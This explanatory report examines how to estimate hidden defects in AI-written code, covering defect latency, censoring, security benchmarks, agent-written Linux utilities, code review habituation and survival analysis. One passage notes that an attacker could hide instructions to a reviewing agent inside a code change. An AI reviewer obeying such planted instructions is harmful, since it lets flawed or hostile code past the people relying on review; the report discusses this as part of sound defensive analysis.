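# Estimating hidden defects in AI-written code before they cause failures

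## What is a latent defect, and why can it not be counted directly?

A latent defect is an undiscovered flaw in the code of a program that is in use. Nearly all software of any size contains some. Programmers catch many defects by reviewing and testing code before release, but the rest remain until a user, a tester or an attacker runs into them, which can take days or decades. Since the 1970s, software engineers have built models to estimate how many defects remain. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call this fault forecasting, which they define as estimating how many faults a system contains now, how often they will cause trouble and how bad the trouble is likely to be.

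AI has made the problem more pressing, because it now writes a large share of new code. Xia and Miller (2026) collect some figures that companies have reported about their own code in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* Google, which also builds AI systems, reports that AI produces 75% of its new code, and Microsoft says AI wrote close to 30% of its codebase. A growing share of this code comes from agents, which are AI systems that write, test or review code over many steps with little supervision. Code that an agent wrote last month has had only a month to fail, so anyone who wants to know now how many defects it contains has to estimate.

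### Defect, failure and vulnerability

A defect, also called a fault or bug, is a flaw in code that can make a program behave wrongly. A failure happens when something triggers a defect and the running program behaves wrongly. One defect can cause thousands of failures or go twenty years without causing any.

A real example fits on one line. Binary search is the standard way to find a value in a sorted list: look at the middle element, discard the half that cannot contain the value, and repeat. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a defect in the version he had written for Java's standard library. It computed the middle position like this:

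```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Here `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part of the list still to be searched. When `low` is 4 and `high` is 9, their sum is 13 and the middle, rounded down, is 6. This calculation is correct for any list a tester would normally try. But Java stores these whole numbers in 32 bits, and the largest one that fits is 2,147,483,647. If the program searches a list of 1.5 billion elements for a value in the upper half, then on the second step `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is too large, so it wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` gives the same middle without the oversized sum.

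The defect had been in Java for about nine years when it broke someone's program. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a version with the same flaw in a textbook, after proving it correct and testing it, and the flaw went unnoticed there for two decades. The line of code stayed the same while people began using it on much larger lists. Lists of a billion elements, unthinkable when Bentley wrote, were common at Google by 2006.

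A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, defines it as a weakness that, when exploited, damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. In Java the oversized sum produces an error message, but in C, as Bloch notes, the program reaches outside the list with unpredictable results. A C program that let a stranger choose the length of the list might therefore contain a vulnerability, while the same line in a program that only searches a list of countries would be a defect but not a vulnerability.

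### Three states of a defect

A defect can be unknown, known but unfixed, or fixed. Only unknown defects are latent, so a bug report ends a defect's latency even before anyone fixes it. Latency therefore depends on what people know, unlike dormancy. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant as long as it causes no error inside the system. A slow memory leak can be active every day and still be latent if nobody has noticed it.

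Project histories usually give the date of a defect's repair more reliably than the date of its discovery, so it is hard to tell how long the defect was unknown. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,068 defects from 100 open-source projects. For each project, they picked one past version that contained many defects, all repaired later. The faulty lines in those versions had already been unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the repair came a median of 293 days later. For some of that time somebody had already reported the problem, so the figures include time spent waiting for repair as well as time hidden. A long-lived defect is also more likely to be present in any one version than a short-lived one, which raises both medians.

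A repair can leave part of a defect in place. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traces several cases in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. In January 2024 a developer repaired a missing length check in the code that filters network traffic, although he had not managed to trigger a crash. A year later a security researcher found a way around the repair. During that year developers regarded the defect as fixed, but part of it was still latent. Repairs can also introduce new defects. In 2006 another developer removed a line to stop two processes from waiting on each other forever, which created a memory leak that lasted until August 2025.

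### Exposure and the chance of discovery

Whether a defect is found depends heavily on exposure, which is how much people or machines have run, tested or examined the code since it was merged into the project's main code. Exposure can be measured in hours of running time, test runs or hours of review. For AI systems, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles driven, task-hours or tool calls. They also complain that hardly anyone records exposure, so failure counts can't be converted into rates. Without that record, a list of incidents doesn't show whether ten failures occurred over a hundred hours or a million.

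The kind of use matters as much as the amount. Engineers call the mix of inputs and conditions that a program meets in actual use its operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard formula. Let P(x) be the share of uses that present input x, and let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

chance of failure per use = sum over all x of P(x) × F(x).

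F is the same for everyone who runs the program, but P depends on how each person uses it. If one search in a thousand at a data company involves a list long enough to trigger Bloch's defect, the company's chance of failure is 0.001 per search. Someone who uses the same code to search 300 phone contacts has no chance of triggering the defect, and could run the code for a lifetime without learning anything about it. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014) tells students of software testing that some faults "can easily remain latent forever".

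The hazard is the chance, per unit of time, that a hidden defect will be found. If a program contains 100 hidden defects at the start of a month and people find 10 of them by the end, the hazard is 10% a month. If the hazard stayed at 10% and no new defects were added, about 28 of the 100 would remain hidden after a year. In practice, more testing raises the hazard, and it tends to fall as people find the easier defects and the harder ones remain.

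The detection delay is the time between the introduction of a defect and its discovery, and a low hazard means a long delay. Qu measured the delay up to the repair for roughly 124,000 repaired kernel defects and found an average of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. The average is much higher because a few defects lasted very long, up to 20.7 years. Defects lasted 4.2 years on average in the code for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, and 1.1 years in BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs safely. Qu says the difference is probably due to exposure, since BPF is constantly tested with masses of automatically generated inputs and CAN bus gets little such testing. A developer could reproduce the 2006 memory leak by running one test script in a loop for about 20 minutes, but apparently nobody had done so in 19 years.

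### Censoring

Those delays come only from defects that somebody eventually found. Defects that are still hidden have no measurable delay yet, and leaving them out makes defects look shorter-lived than they are. Statisticians call this problem censoring, which occurs when a study ends before some defects have appeared.

Xia and Miller followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to the end of May 2026, recording when a later change altered or removed each line. The time in which someone might correct a line ranged from thirteen months for one merged at the start to none for one merged on the last day. They therefore treat an untouched line as censored, meaning that it lasted at least as long as they watched it, and do not conclude that it was free of defects.

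The kernel data show how far censoring can mislead. Defects introduced in 2010 had an average life of 9.9 years, and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8. But Qu collected the data in January 2026, when a defect from 2022 could be at most four years old. Qu therefore prefers to measure the share of defects found within a year, which rose from 54% for 2018 to 69% for 2022. This comparison is fairer, but censoring still affects it because each percentage is based only on the defects found so far. For 2022 the total is 11,090, of which about 7,650 were found within a year. If another 3,000 are found over the next decade, the 69% will fall to 54%. Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody can tell yet how much.

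### The stock identity

A simple piece of bookkeeping ties these ideas together. Let H be the number of hidden defects at the start of a month, I the number that new code and repairs introduce during it, and D the number that people discover. Then

H(next month) = H(this month) + I − D.

The equation leaves out repairs of known defects, except where they introduce new ones, because a defect stops being latent when somebody finds it. It treats latent defects like water in a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out. Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues (2009), in *A COQUALMO-based Case Study and Derived Decision Support Scheme*, trace this comparison to work by Jones in 1975 and Boehm in 1981. COQUALMO, the model they use, estimates how many defects enter based on the size and character of a project, then multiplies that number by the fraction that each kind of check misses. If 1,000 defects enter and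 three checks remove 30%, 40% and 50% of what reaches them, 210 remain. If each check removes ten percentage points less, 336 remain, which is 60% more. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to the removal rates, which in COQUALMO came from a two-round survey of experts.

Experts had to supply the numbers because discovery is the only flow that anyone observes. Two invented projects show what that costs:

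| Defects in one month | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden at the start | 100 | 2,000 |
| Introduced | 10 | 200 |
| Discovered | 20 | 20 |
| Hidden at the end | 90 | 2,180 |

Both managers see 20 new bug reports. In project A, users and testers find about a fifth of the hidden defects each month, and the number remaining is falling. In project B, they find about one in a hundred, and the number remaining is growing. A low count of reported bugs can mean that the code is good or that it has had little use or testing, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. Norman Fenton warns in *New Directions* that testers may have found few faults in a module simply because they did not test it properly.

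Searching until no defects are left is impractical because even simple code can have too many possible inputs to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. AI agents can help with the search, but they do not produce a count. In experiments by Lieret and colleagues, the best model fixed 4.7% of the 4,068 defects when it had to find them itself. On a subset of 20 projects, the same model fixed 75.3% when given the original bug reports, so most of the difficulty was in finding the defects. Newer models will probably do better.

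Waiting to see which defects get repaired gives a fuller count, but still an incomplete one. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2,457 defects that were present in 20 projects on 1 January 2025 and that the maintainers, the people who look after a project, repaired over the next 18 months. The best AI search of the same code found about a fifth of these. Most of the other problems that the AI agents reported were also real, so neither list is close to complete. Reviewers also disagreed about which entries were valid. When an AI agent and a human each rechecked a sample of 100, the agent rejected 17 and the human 12, but they both rejected only 6. The list also took a year and a half to accumulate, and an early estimate is supposed to avoid that delay.

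### Three sources of evidence

Researchers have three partial ways to work around the missing numbers. One is to estimate the inflow, I, from field studies of AI-written code. In these studies, researchers scan changes at the merge for known flawed patterns, or follow the code afterwards and record how often someone has to correct it. Multiplying either rate by the amount of new code gives a rough value for I, but it covers only the defects that the scan or follow-up caught.

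In reliability growth modeling, an analyst fits a curve to the defects found so far and extends it to predict future discoveries. If discoveries slow while exposure holds steady, fewer defects probably remain. Paina and colleagues did this with their 20 projects and estimated that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the defects in the January 2025 code within ten years, three to four times the number they had seen. Insurers face a similar task when they estimate how many accidents have happened but have not yet been reported by customers.

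Capture-recapture estimates the share of defects that every reviewer missed, without a long wait. Two reviewers search the same code separately and compare their lists. The more the lists overlap, the fewer defects probably remain. This assumes that one reviewer finding a defect doesn't make the other more likely to find it, which is doubtful for AI reviewers. In the PROBE experiments, among defects of the same type, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' repairs.

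## How many defects does AI-written code contain when it is merged?

In the stock identity, the inflow I is the number of hidden defects that enter a project each month. It depends on three other numbers:

I = thousands of lines merged × defects per thousand lines as written × share of defects that the checks before the merge miss.

If a project merges 50,000 lines in a month, the code has 4 defects per thousand lines, and review and testing miss half of them, the project gains 100 hidden defects. Any project can count the lines it merges, but the defect rate and the share of defects missed are much harder to measure, and the published results on AI-written code seem to contradict each other. Veracode (2026), which sells code-scanning tools, found a security flaw in almost four out of ten pieces of AI-written code. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller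 and Heymann, 2026) found fewer failures in AI-written programs than in well-known human-written programs that do the same job.

### Tasks that invite a mistake

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes how the company tests AI models. In each of 80 tasks, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. There is a safe way and an unsafe way to solve every task, and the comment does not mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw, with five tasks for each combination:

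- SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a command to a database
- cross-site scripting, in which a user's text runs as code in a web page that other people open
- log injection, in which a user's text goes unfiltered into the program's log, where it can forge entries
- weak cryptography, such as an encryption method that attackers can break

Veracode then checks the answers with its own static analysis scanner, which looks for known flawed patterns without running the code.

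Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56% in July 2026, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks. On 29 October Veracode reported a new average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%. The top score was one percentage point higher than the 72% Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although the company, in calling 73% a record, gave the previous high as 68%.

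These averages combine very different pass rates for different kinds of flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) lists October pass rates of 87.4% for cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting and 12.6% for log injection. A model can usually avoid the first two kinds of flaw by choosing a standard safe method that appeared many times in its training data. To prevent log injection, it has to identify which data came from a user and trace that data through several functions.

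Vonk also noticed that these four rates average 50.4%, well below the headline 62%. He wondered whether Veracode had more tasks in some categories than in others. If the company still uses five tasks per combination, every category counts equally, so that can't be the reason. The gap is smaller in the spring and July figures, at six or seven points. The 62% matches the average of the 18 models on the October leaderboard, so perhaps the headline covers only the newest models while the breakdowns include older ones. Until Veracode explains the difference, a forecaster should put the failure rate on these tasks between 38% and 50%.

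Some of the apparent six-point gain may come from adding stronger models to the list, since Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. To learn whether AI is worse than people at these tasks, someone would also have to give the same 80 tasks to human programmers and compare the pass rates.

Other tests produce even lower scores. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Ilya Kabanov gave four models 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to elicit. Checkmarx, which also sells code security, paid for the study and says it did not influence the design or the conclusions.

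Some researchers attack the finished code instead of scanning it. In SecureVibeBench, a benchmark that Shafique and colleagues describe, agents add features to existing programs, and testers then run known exploits against the result. The best agent produced a change that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. A working exploit is better evidence than a scanner's warning because it proves that an attacker can use the defect. But the benchmark covers only memory errors, and it recreates situations in which programmers had introduced a vulnerability into real code, so its failure rate will be far too high for ordinary changes. That rate also includes changes that didn't work.

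### Ten Linux utilities

Shafique and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities, including `grep`, which searches text, and `make`, which builds software. The agents worked from the user manuals and could not look at the existing programs or run them, although the model may have seen some of their code in training. They turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, planned the program and wrote it in C. Other agents, starting afresh, then audited the code for errors and security flaws and sent it back for repair, with up to 20 rounds of security audits. A human settled any questions the manual left open.

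The researchers then compared the new programs with the latest human-written versions by fuzz testing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input to see whether it crashes or hangs. Miller co-wrote the 1990 paper that introduced the method. The team used 4,280 random test cases, totaling about 12 gigabytes, and AFL++, a tool that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and varies the most promising inputs. The agents were not allowed to use fuzz testing while they wrote the programs, so they could not prepare for these tests.

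The team traced every failure to a line of code and counted each cause once per program. The last three rows of this table follow from their descriptions and line counts:

| | Human versions | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 71,578 | 65,970 |
| Distinct crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Distinct hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Failures caused by shared libraries | 6 | 3 |
| Failures caused by the program's own code | 13 | 2 |
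| Own-code failures per thousand lines | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Both crashes in the AI versions came from older libraries that the human versions also use. Shafique and colleagues write that AI-written code was more likely to hang, but this is true only as a share of failures. Hangs were three of the five failures in the AI versions and four of the nineteen in the human versions, so the AI versions hung slightly less often in absolute numbers.

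Many of the crashes in the human-written programs were memory errors of a very old kind. The file-transfer program `tnftp`, for example, reads a number typed by the user into a 32-bit integer. A large enough number wraps round to a negative one, as in Bloch's binary search. The program checks that the number is not too high but not whether it is below zero, so it reads outside its list and crashes. The AI versions had no memory errors in their own code. One of the two failures that their own code did cause was in `ptx`, which makes an index of the words in a text. The agents had been told to avoid needlessly slow methods, but they chose one whose running time grows with the square of the file size when the file has no line breaks. The program ran for over ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file.

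The exact ratio is very uncertain because there were so few failures, and `tnftp` alone accounts for 7 of the 19 human failures. Still, the human programs have had years of use and repair, so it is impressive that the new code did better at all.

The bigger limitation is that fuzz testing only catches crashes and hangs, so a program that gives the wrong answer passes. During development, the researchers discovered that the AI version of `less`, which displays text a page at a time, accepted eleven command-line options and then ignored them. These defects had gone undetected through four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. They are only one type of defect in one program, but eleven ignored options in 19,582 lines come to 0.56 defects per thousand lines, nearly 20 times the rate of own-code failures in the fuzz tests.

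`make` was worse. It passed all the tests the agents wrote and more than 20 rounds of audits, but could build little beyond a simple C program. The team discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and repairing it took about another week. A less careful team could have merged the program without those repairs.

### Why the results disagree

The age of the models explains some of the older figures. Pearce and colleagues, as cited by Shafique and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant, produced for a 2022 study. In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that programmers who could consult an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who could not, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Both experiments used short programs and assistants now long out of date.

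But the same model appears in both the better and the worse of the newer results, so the choice of tasks evidently matters at least as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the Wisconsin utilities and was also one of the four models in Kabanov's test, where none produced working and secure code more than 36% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 68% of Veracode's tasks and at most 36% of Kabanov's. Kabanov also required the code to work, but that explains little of the gap, since his models' code worked at least 83% of the time and at most 43% of the working answers were free of the intended flaw.

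Security benchmarks use tasks in which it is easy to introduce a vulnerability. This is a sensible way to compare models, because ordinary code offers few chances for such mistakes, so a test made from it would need to be enormous. For the same reason, the failure rate on these benchmarks can't be applied to ordinary code.

The tests also count different things. The Wisconsin team's method would miss a web page that is open to cross-site scripting, because the flaw doesn't make the page crash or hang. Veracode's four categories leave out memory errors and endless loops. A flagged pattern is also not always a real defect. After reading the October results, Vonk checked the code of his own website. The part that stores sign-ups for a waiting list never writes the address to the log and rejects any address with a space or a line break, so log injection is impossible there. He had to follow the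 address all the way through the code to be sure. His search page relies on an outside library to make some text safe, and he points out that none of Veracode's tests would catch the problem if the library failed to do so.

The largest difference is probably the amount of supervision. In Veracode's tests, a model gets one attempt, no security instructions and no review. The Wisconsin agents worked with written rules for secure C code, tools for detecting memory errors, repeated audits and an experienced human who settled disputes. Veracode also found that models that reason step by step before answering do better. GPT-5 reasoning models passed 70% to 72% of the tasks, compared with an average of 55%. Most merged code gets more supervision than the code in Veracode's tests and less than the Wisconsin code.

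### From failures per task to defects per thousand lines

The 38% failure rate in Veracode's test applies to places in code where a security flaw is possible, and most lines of code are not such places. Applying the rate to all code would therefore overstate the number of flaws. For example, if a typical answer in the test is 20 lines long, a thousand lines would contain 50 such answers and 19 security flaws, which would make nearly every AI-written program disastrously insecure.

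The pass rate becomes more useful if a forecaster counts those places. Here are two invented programs of 10,000 lines each, with the October failure rates for each kind of flaw:

| Place where a flaw is possible | Failure rate | Web shop: places | Web shop: expected flaws | Data tool: places | Data tool: expected flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query using a user's text | 16.3% | 40 | 6.5 | 10 | 1.6 |
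| Use of cryptography | 12.6% | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| User's text shown on a web page | 82.0% | 30 | 24.6 | 0 | 0 |
| User's text written to a log | 87.4% | 60 | 52.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 135 | 84 | 10 | 2 |

The web shop would have about 8.4 flaws per thousand lines and the data tool 0.16, a roughly fiftyfold difference with the same model and the same pass rates. The overall pass rate of 62% implies a flaw in 38% of the places, which is too low for the web shop, where 62% would have one, and too high for the data tool, where 16% would.

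Even these numbers are crude. They cover four kinds of flaw and leave out ordinary defects, such as a wrong total on an invoice. They are also based on the assumptions that the programmer gave no security instructions, that the scanner was always right and that nobody fixed anything before the merge. Many modern web frameworks make text safe by default, so a real web shop would have fewer places where a model could go wrong. But the calculation does use the right unit, because a rate per task can only be applied to a number of comparable tasks, not to a number of lines.

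### Can reviewers keep up?

Reviewers catch some defects before they reach the main code. On most teams, a programmer or agent submits a change as a pull request, and someone else reads it before the merge. AI has greatly increased the number of pull requests, while the number of people who can read them has stayed about the same.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company got close to its target in the tenth month. By then, according to its own labels, about 90% of pull requests came from AI, up from almost none.

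Each reviewer eventually handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the share of changes that developers later undid or had to fix after the merge stayed flat. This is the best large comparison of AI-written code with the human code that came before it, because it covers real work in the same company. Conditions there were unusually favorable for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use the tools, so other companies may do worse.

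The number of defects can rise even when the defect rate stays flat. If the company merges twice as many changes and the same share are faulty, twice as many faulty changes enter the code. The changes also grew larger, so the defect rate per line may have fallen somewhat.

The flat rate has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps AI-written code is about as good as the code it replaced, and the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention. Or perhaps the new code has more defects, but the same number of people, now responsible for twice as much code, notice a smaller share of them. Censoring adds to the doubt, because AI's share of pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and much of the AI-written code therefore had only a few months to cause problems before the study ended.

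Suppose, for illustration, that 100 defects a month reach review and reviewers catch 30 of them, so 70 get through. Then output doubles, so 200 defects reach review, and the rushed reviewers catch only 20% of them. Now 160 get through. Of the 90 extra defects, 70 come from the doubling and 20 from the weaker review. For a forecaster, the volume of code may well matter more than how rushed the reviewers are.

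Reviewers may also relax as they get used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

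Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, though they admit they could not measure whether the code had improved. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds less to criticize will approve more and comment less. Stronger evidence for habit is that approval rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. If the agents had simply improved, the date should have mattered more.

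The median wait before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests sat in the queue longer and reviewers spent less time examining them, but the data do not include reading time. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of habituation in the wording of about 26,900 review comments, with mixed results. It used the same dataset and the same 400 reviewers, so it adds little independent support.

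In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) calls trying to preserve human review a mistake. He argues that people approve AI-written changes because the code looks right and the tests pass, so their approval guarantees very little, and that they cannot keep up with the changes. Developers at large organizations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and he cites research at Microsoft suggesting that it seldom catches deep errors in logic. He would have independent agents review most changes and keep human approval for risky or legally sensitive ones.

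The paper contains no new data, but some of He and colleagues' results fit its argument. If human review had been catching a large share of serious defects, the rate of later fixes should have risen as review declined, but so far it has not. The Wisconsin results are less encouraging. Repeated audits by agents found many real defects, including some that earlier rounds had missed, but they also approved a version of `make` that barely worked. One audit of `grep` reported a defect that did not exist, and the repair broke a correct feature until the next audit reversed it. Shafique and colleagues conclude that an agent's approval is not strong evidence that a program is complete.

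Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes that it makes, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside a change. To reduce missed defects, he proposes using several agents, preferably based on different models, and merging only when they agree. This helps less if the agents miss the same defects, and in the PROBE experiments repeated runs of one model tended to find the same ones. For now, a forecaster has no good reason to assume that agents catch a particular share of defects, and should measure that share on the project's own code.

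### A range for the inflow

None of these studies provides a general number of defects per thousand merged lines. The Wisconsin figure of 0.03 is a lower bound, since it counts only crashes and hangs in heavily audited code, and there is no comparable upper bound. It is safer to start with the number of defects found per thousand lines of a project's own human-written code within, say, a year of merging, and then compare AI-written code with that rate.

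A forecaster can defend a range of 0.3 to 2 for that ratio, with 1 as the central guess. The low end comes from the Wisconsin study, where the AI versions had about 0.3 times as many failures per thousand lines as the human ones, including failures caused by libraries. It suits projects with similarly thorough audits and an experienced person in charge. The central guess comes from He and colleagues, whose company saw no change in the share of merged changes that later needed fixing. The high end is a judgment based on a more pessimistic reading of the same data. If people now notice half as large a share of defects as before, an unchanged rate of fixes would mean twice as many defects. A project that merges AI-written code without review could exceed 2.

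For example, a project that merged 25,000 human-written lines a month, with 2 defects per thousand lines, would have added 50 defects a month. If it now merges 50,000 AI-written lines a month, it would add between 30 and 200, with 100 as the central guess. These figures are too low to the extent that the project's history omits undiscovered defects. For web applications, the four flaws in Veracode's tests are also worth estimating separately, by counting the places where they could occur.

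The range is wide, but a project that has doubled its output is adding more hidden defects each month than before unless its AI-written code has at most half as many defects per line as its human-written code had.

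## How long do defects in AI-written code stay hidden?

Agents wrote little production code before 2025, so much of their code is still too new for its defects to have appeared. Researchers who track this code after it is merged therefore use survival analysis, a family of methods for estimating how long something takes to happen, even when it has not yet happened in many cases. Medical researchers use the same methods to estimate how long patients live after a treatment.

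### How survival analysis works

Suppose a team merges ten changes and wants to know how long a change lasts before it needs a bug fix. Two changes need a fix after one month, a third after four months and a fourth after eight months. The other six have needed no fix by the end of the study, but three of them are only two months old, two are five months old and one is a year old.

The Kaplan-Meier method takes the fixes in order of age. At each age, it works out what share of the changes still under observation got through without a fix, then multiplies the shares together:

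| Age in months | Changes under observation | Fixes | Share that got through | Share still without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 64% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 32% |

Five of the ten changes are still being followed at four months, because two have already had a fix and three were too young to follow that long. The share without a fix first drops below half at eight months, so that is the estimated median time to a fix. If the team dropped the six changes that had no fix by the end of follow-up, the remaining delays would be 1, 1, 4 and 8 months, with a median of 2.5. If it counted those six as free of defects, it would conclude that 40% of changes need a fix, but the estimate is 68% within eight months.

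The method assumes that recent changes will turn out like older ones, which is doubtful for AI-written code because the most recent changes come from newer models.

To compare AI-written code with human code, researchers usually estimate a hazard ratio, using a method called Cox regression:

hazard for AI-written lines = hazard ratio × hazard for human-written lines of the same age.

If developers change 2% of the remaining human lines in a given month after they were written, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means they change 3% of the remaining AI lines of the same age. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. Careful studies compare lines within the same project, since some projects rewrite their code much more often than others.

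Developers may also delete a line before anyone finds its defect, such as when they remove a function to make room for a new feature. Statisticians call the deletion a competing event because it rules out a later bug fix. Treating the deleted line as censored would imply that it could still get a fix, which overstates the share of lines that ever get one. A cumulative incidence curve instead estimates the share of all lines that get a fix by a given age, and Fine-Gray regression compares two such curves. The stock identity leaves out deletions, so it overstates the hidden stock of a project that deletes a lot of code.

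### Thirteen months in 182 projects

Xia and Miller started with 2,860 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept 182 in which both agents and people contributed steadily. They identified agents' work by signatures in the commits (saved sets of changes), such as a line naming Claude as co-author. When a later commit changed or removed a line of code, they classified that commit's purpose using rules about file types and the wording of the commit message, with a language model for unclear cases. They also scanned the files before and after each commit for security weaknesses and for outside packages with known vulnerabilities.

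| AI-written code compared with human code | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change to a line | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security weaknesses at the merge, per line | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
| Serious security weaknesses at the merge, per line | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |
| Vulnerable outside packages, per line that lists packages | 1.10 | 1.06–1.15 |

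Developers and agents changed AI-written lines about as often as human lines, but a larger share of the changes to AI-written lines were bug fixes, security fixes or reverts, which undo an earlier change. Allowing for competing events only lowered the estimate from 1.49 to 1.46. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines.

The raw counts give a different impression because the agents' lines were younger on average and there had been less time for anyone to change them. By the end of the study, 75.8% of the agents' lines were still untouched, compared with 65.6% of the human lines.

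The 4.0% is a share of lines and can't be read as a count of defects, because one fix can replace many lines, including sound ones. If each fix replaced ten of the lines counted in the 4.0%, that would mean four fixes per thousand lines.

Corrective commits also became more common after agents' share of a project's code grew. When the share was ten percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. In a project where 20% of commits are corrective, that would raise the figure to about 21%. People's own commits followed the same pattern, so the increase was not just agents fixing their own code. But the model, as Xia and Miller describe it, does not adjust for the calendar month. Agents' share grew over the year, and the use of AI to find bugs probably did too, which would also produce more fixes.

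For every ten percentage points more changes that a project merged without review, its hazard ratio for AI-written code was about 6% higher. This is weak evidence that review removes defects, because the ratio covers all later changes, including new features, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Projects that changed their test files more often also had a higher ratio, though not significantly. This suggests the opposite of Xia and Miller's claim that weak testing was associated with a higher ratio. Together, the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

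### Different measurements, different verdicts

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found a more favorable result. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects through the end of 2025. All the pull requests had been opened by August of that year. When they weighted pull requests equally, the hazard ratio for any change was 0.83, meaning AI-written code lasted longer than human-written code. When they weighted lines equally, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

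The share of code that developers change depends on whether each line or each pull request counts equally. In the paper's invented example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines but the code of only 1% of the pull requests. In the real data, a single pull request contributed about 42% of all the lines written by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks.

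As Rahman and colleagues point out, code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. They reasoned that if defects in AI-written code surfaced later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that change it. The shares were 35.6% for AI-written code and 32.5% for human code, which they considered too close to suggest a problem. But this test can't detect defects that were still hidden at the end of 2025. The hazard ratio fell from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.65 after 90 days, perhaps because the surviving code was sound or because fewer people were working on it.

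*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) analyzed the same pull requests in 88 ways. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, 42 of the 44 estimates were below 1. For Devin, the result depended on the method of calculating uncertainty. Lines in the same project often change together, so the 644,177 lines contain much less information than the same number of independent observations. Ignoring this made one confidence interval about 50 times too narrow. In comparisons across projects, the number of analyses showing that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code fell from 15 of 22 to 3 after the correction. Comparisons within projects found no difference, but they could only have detected one of about threefold or more.

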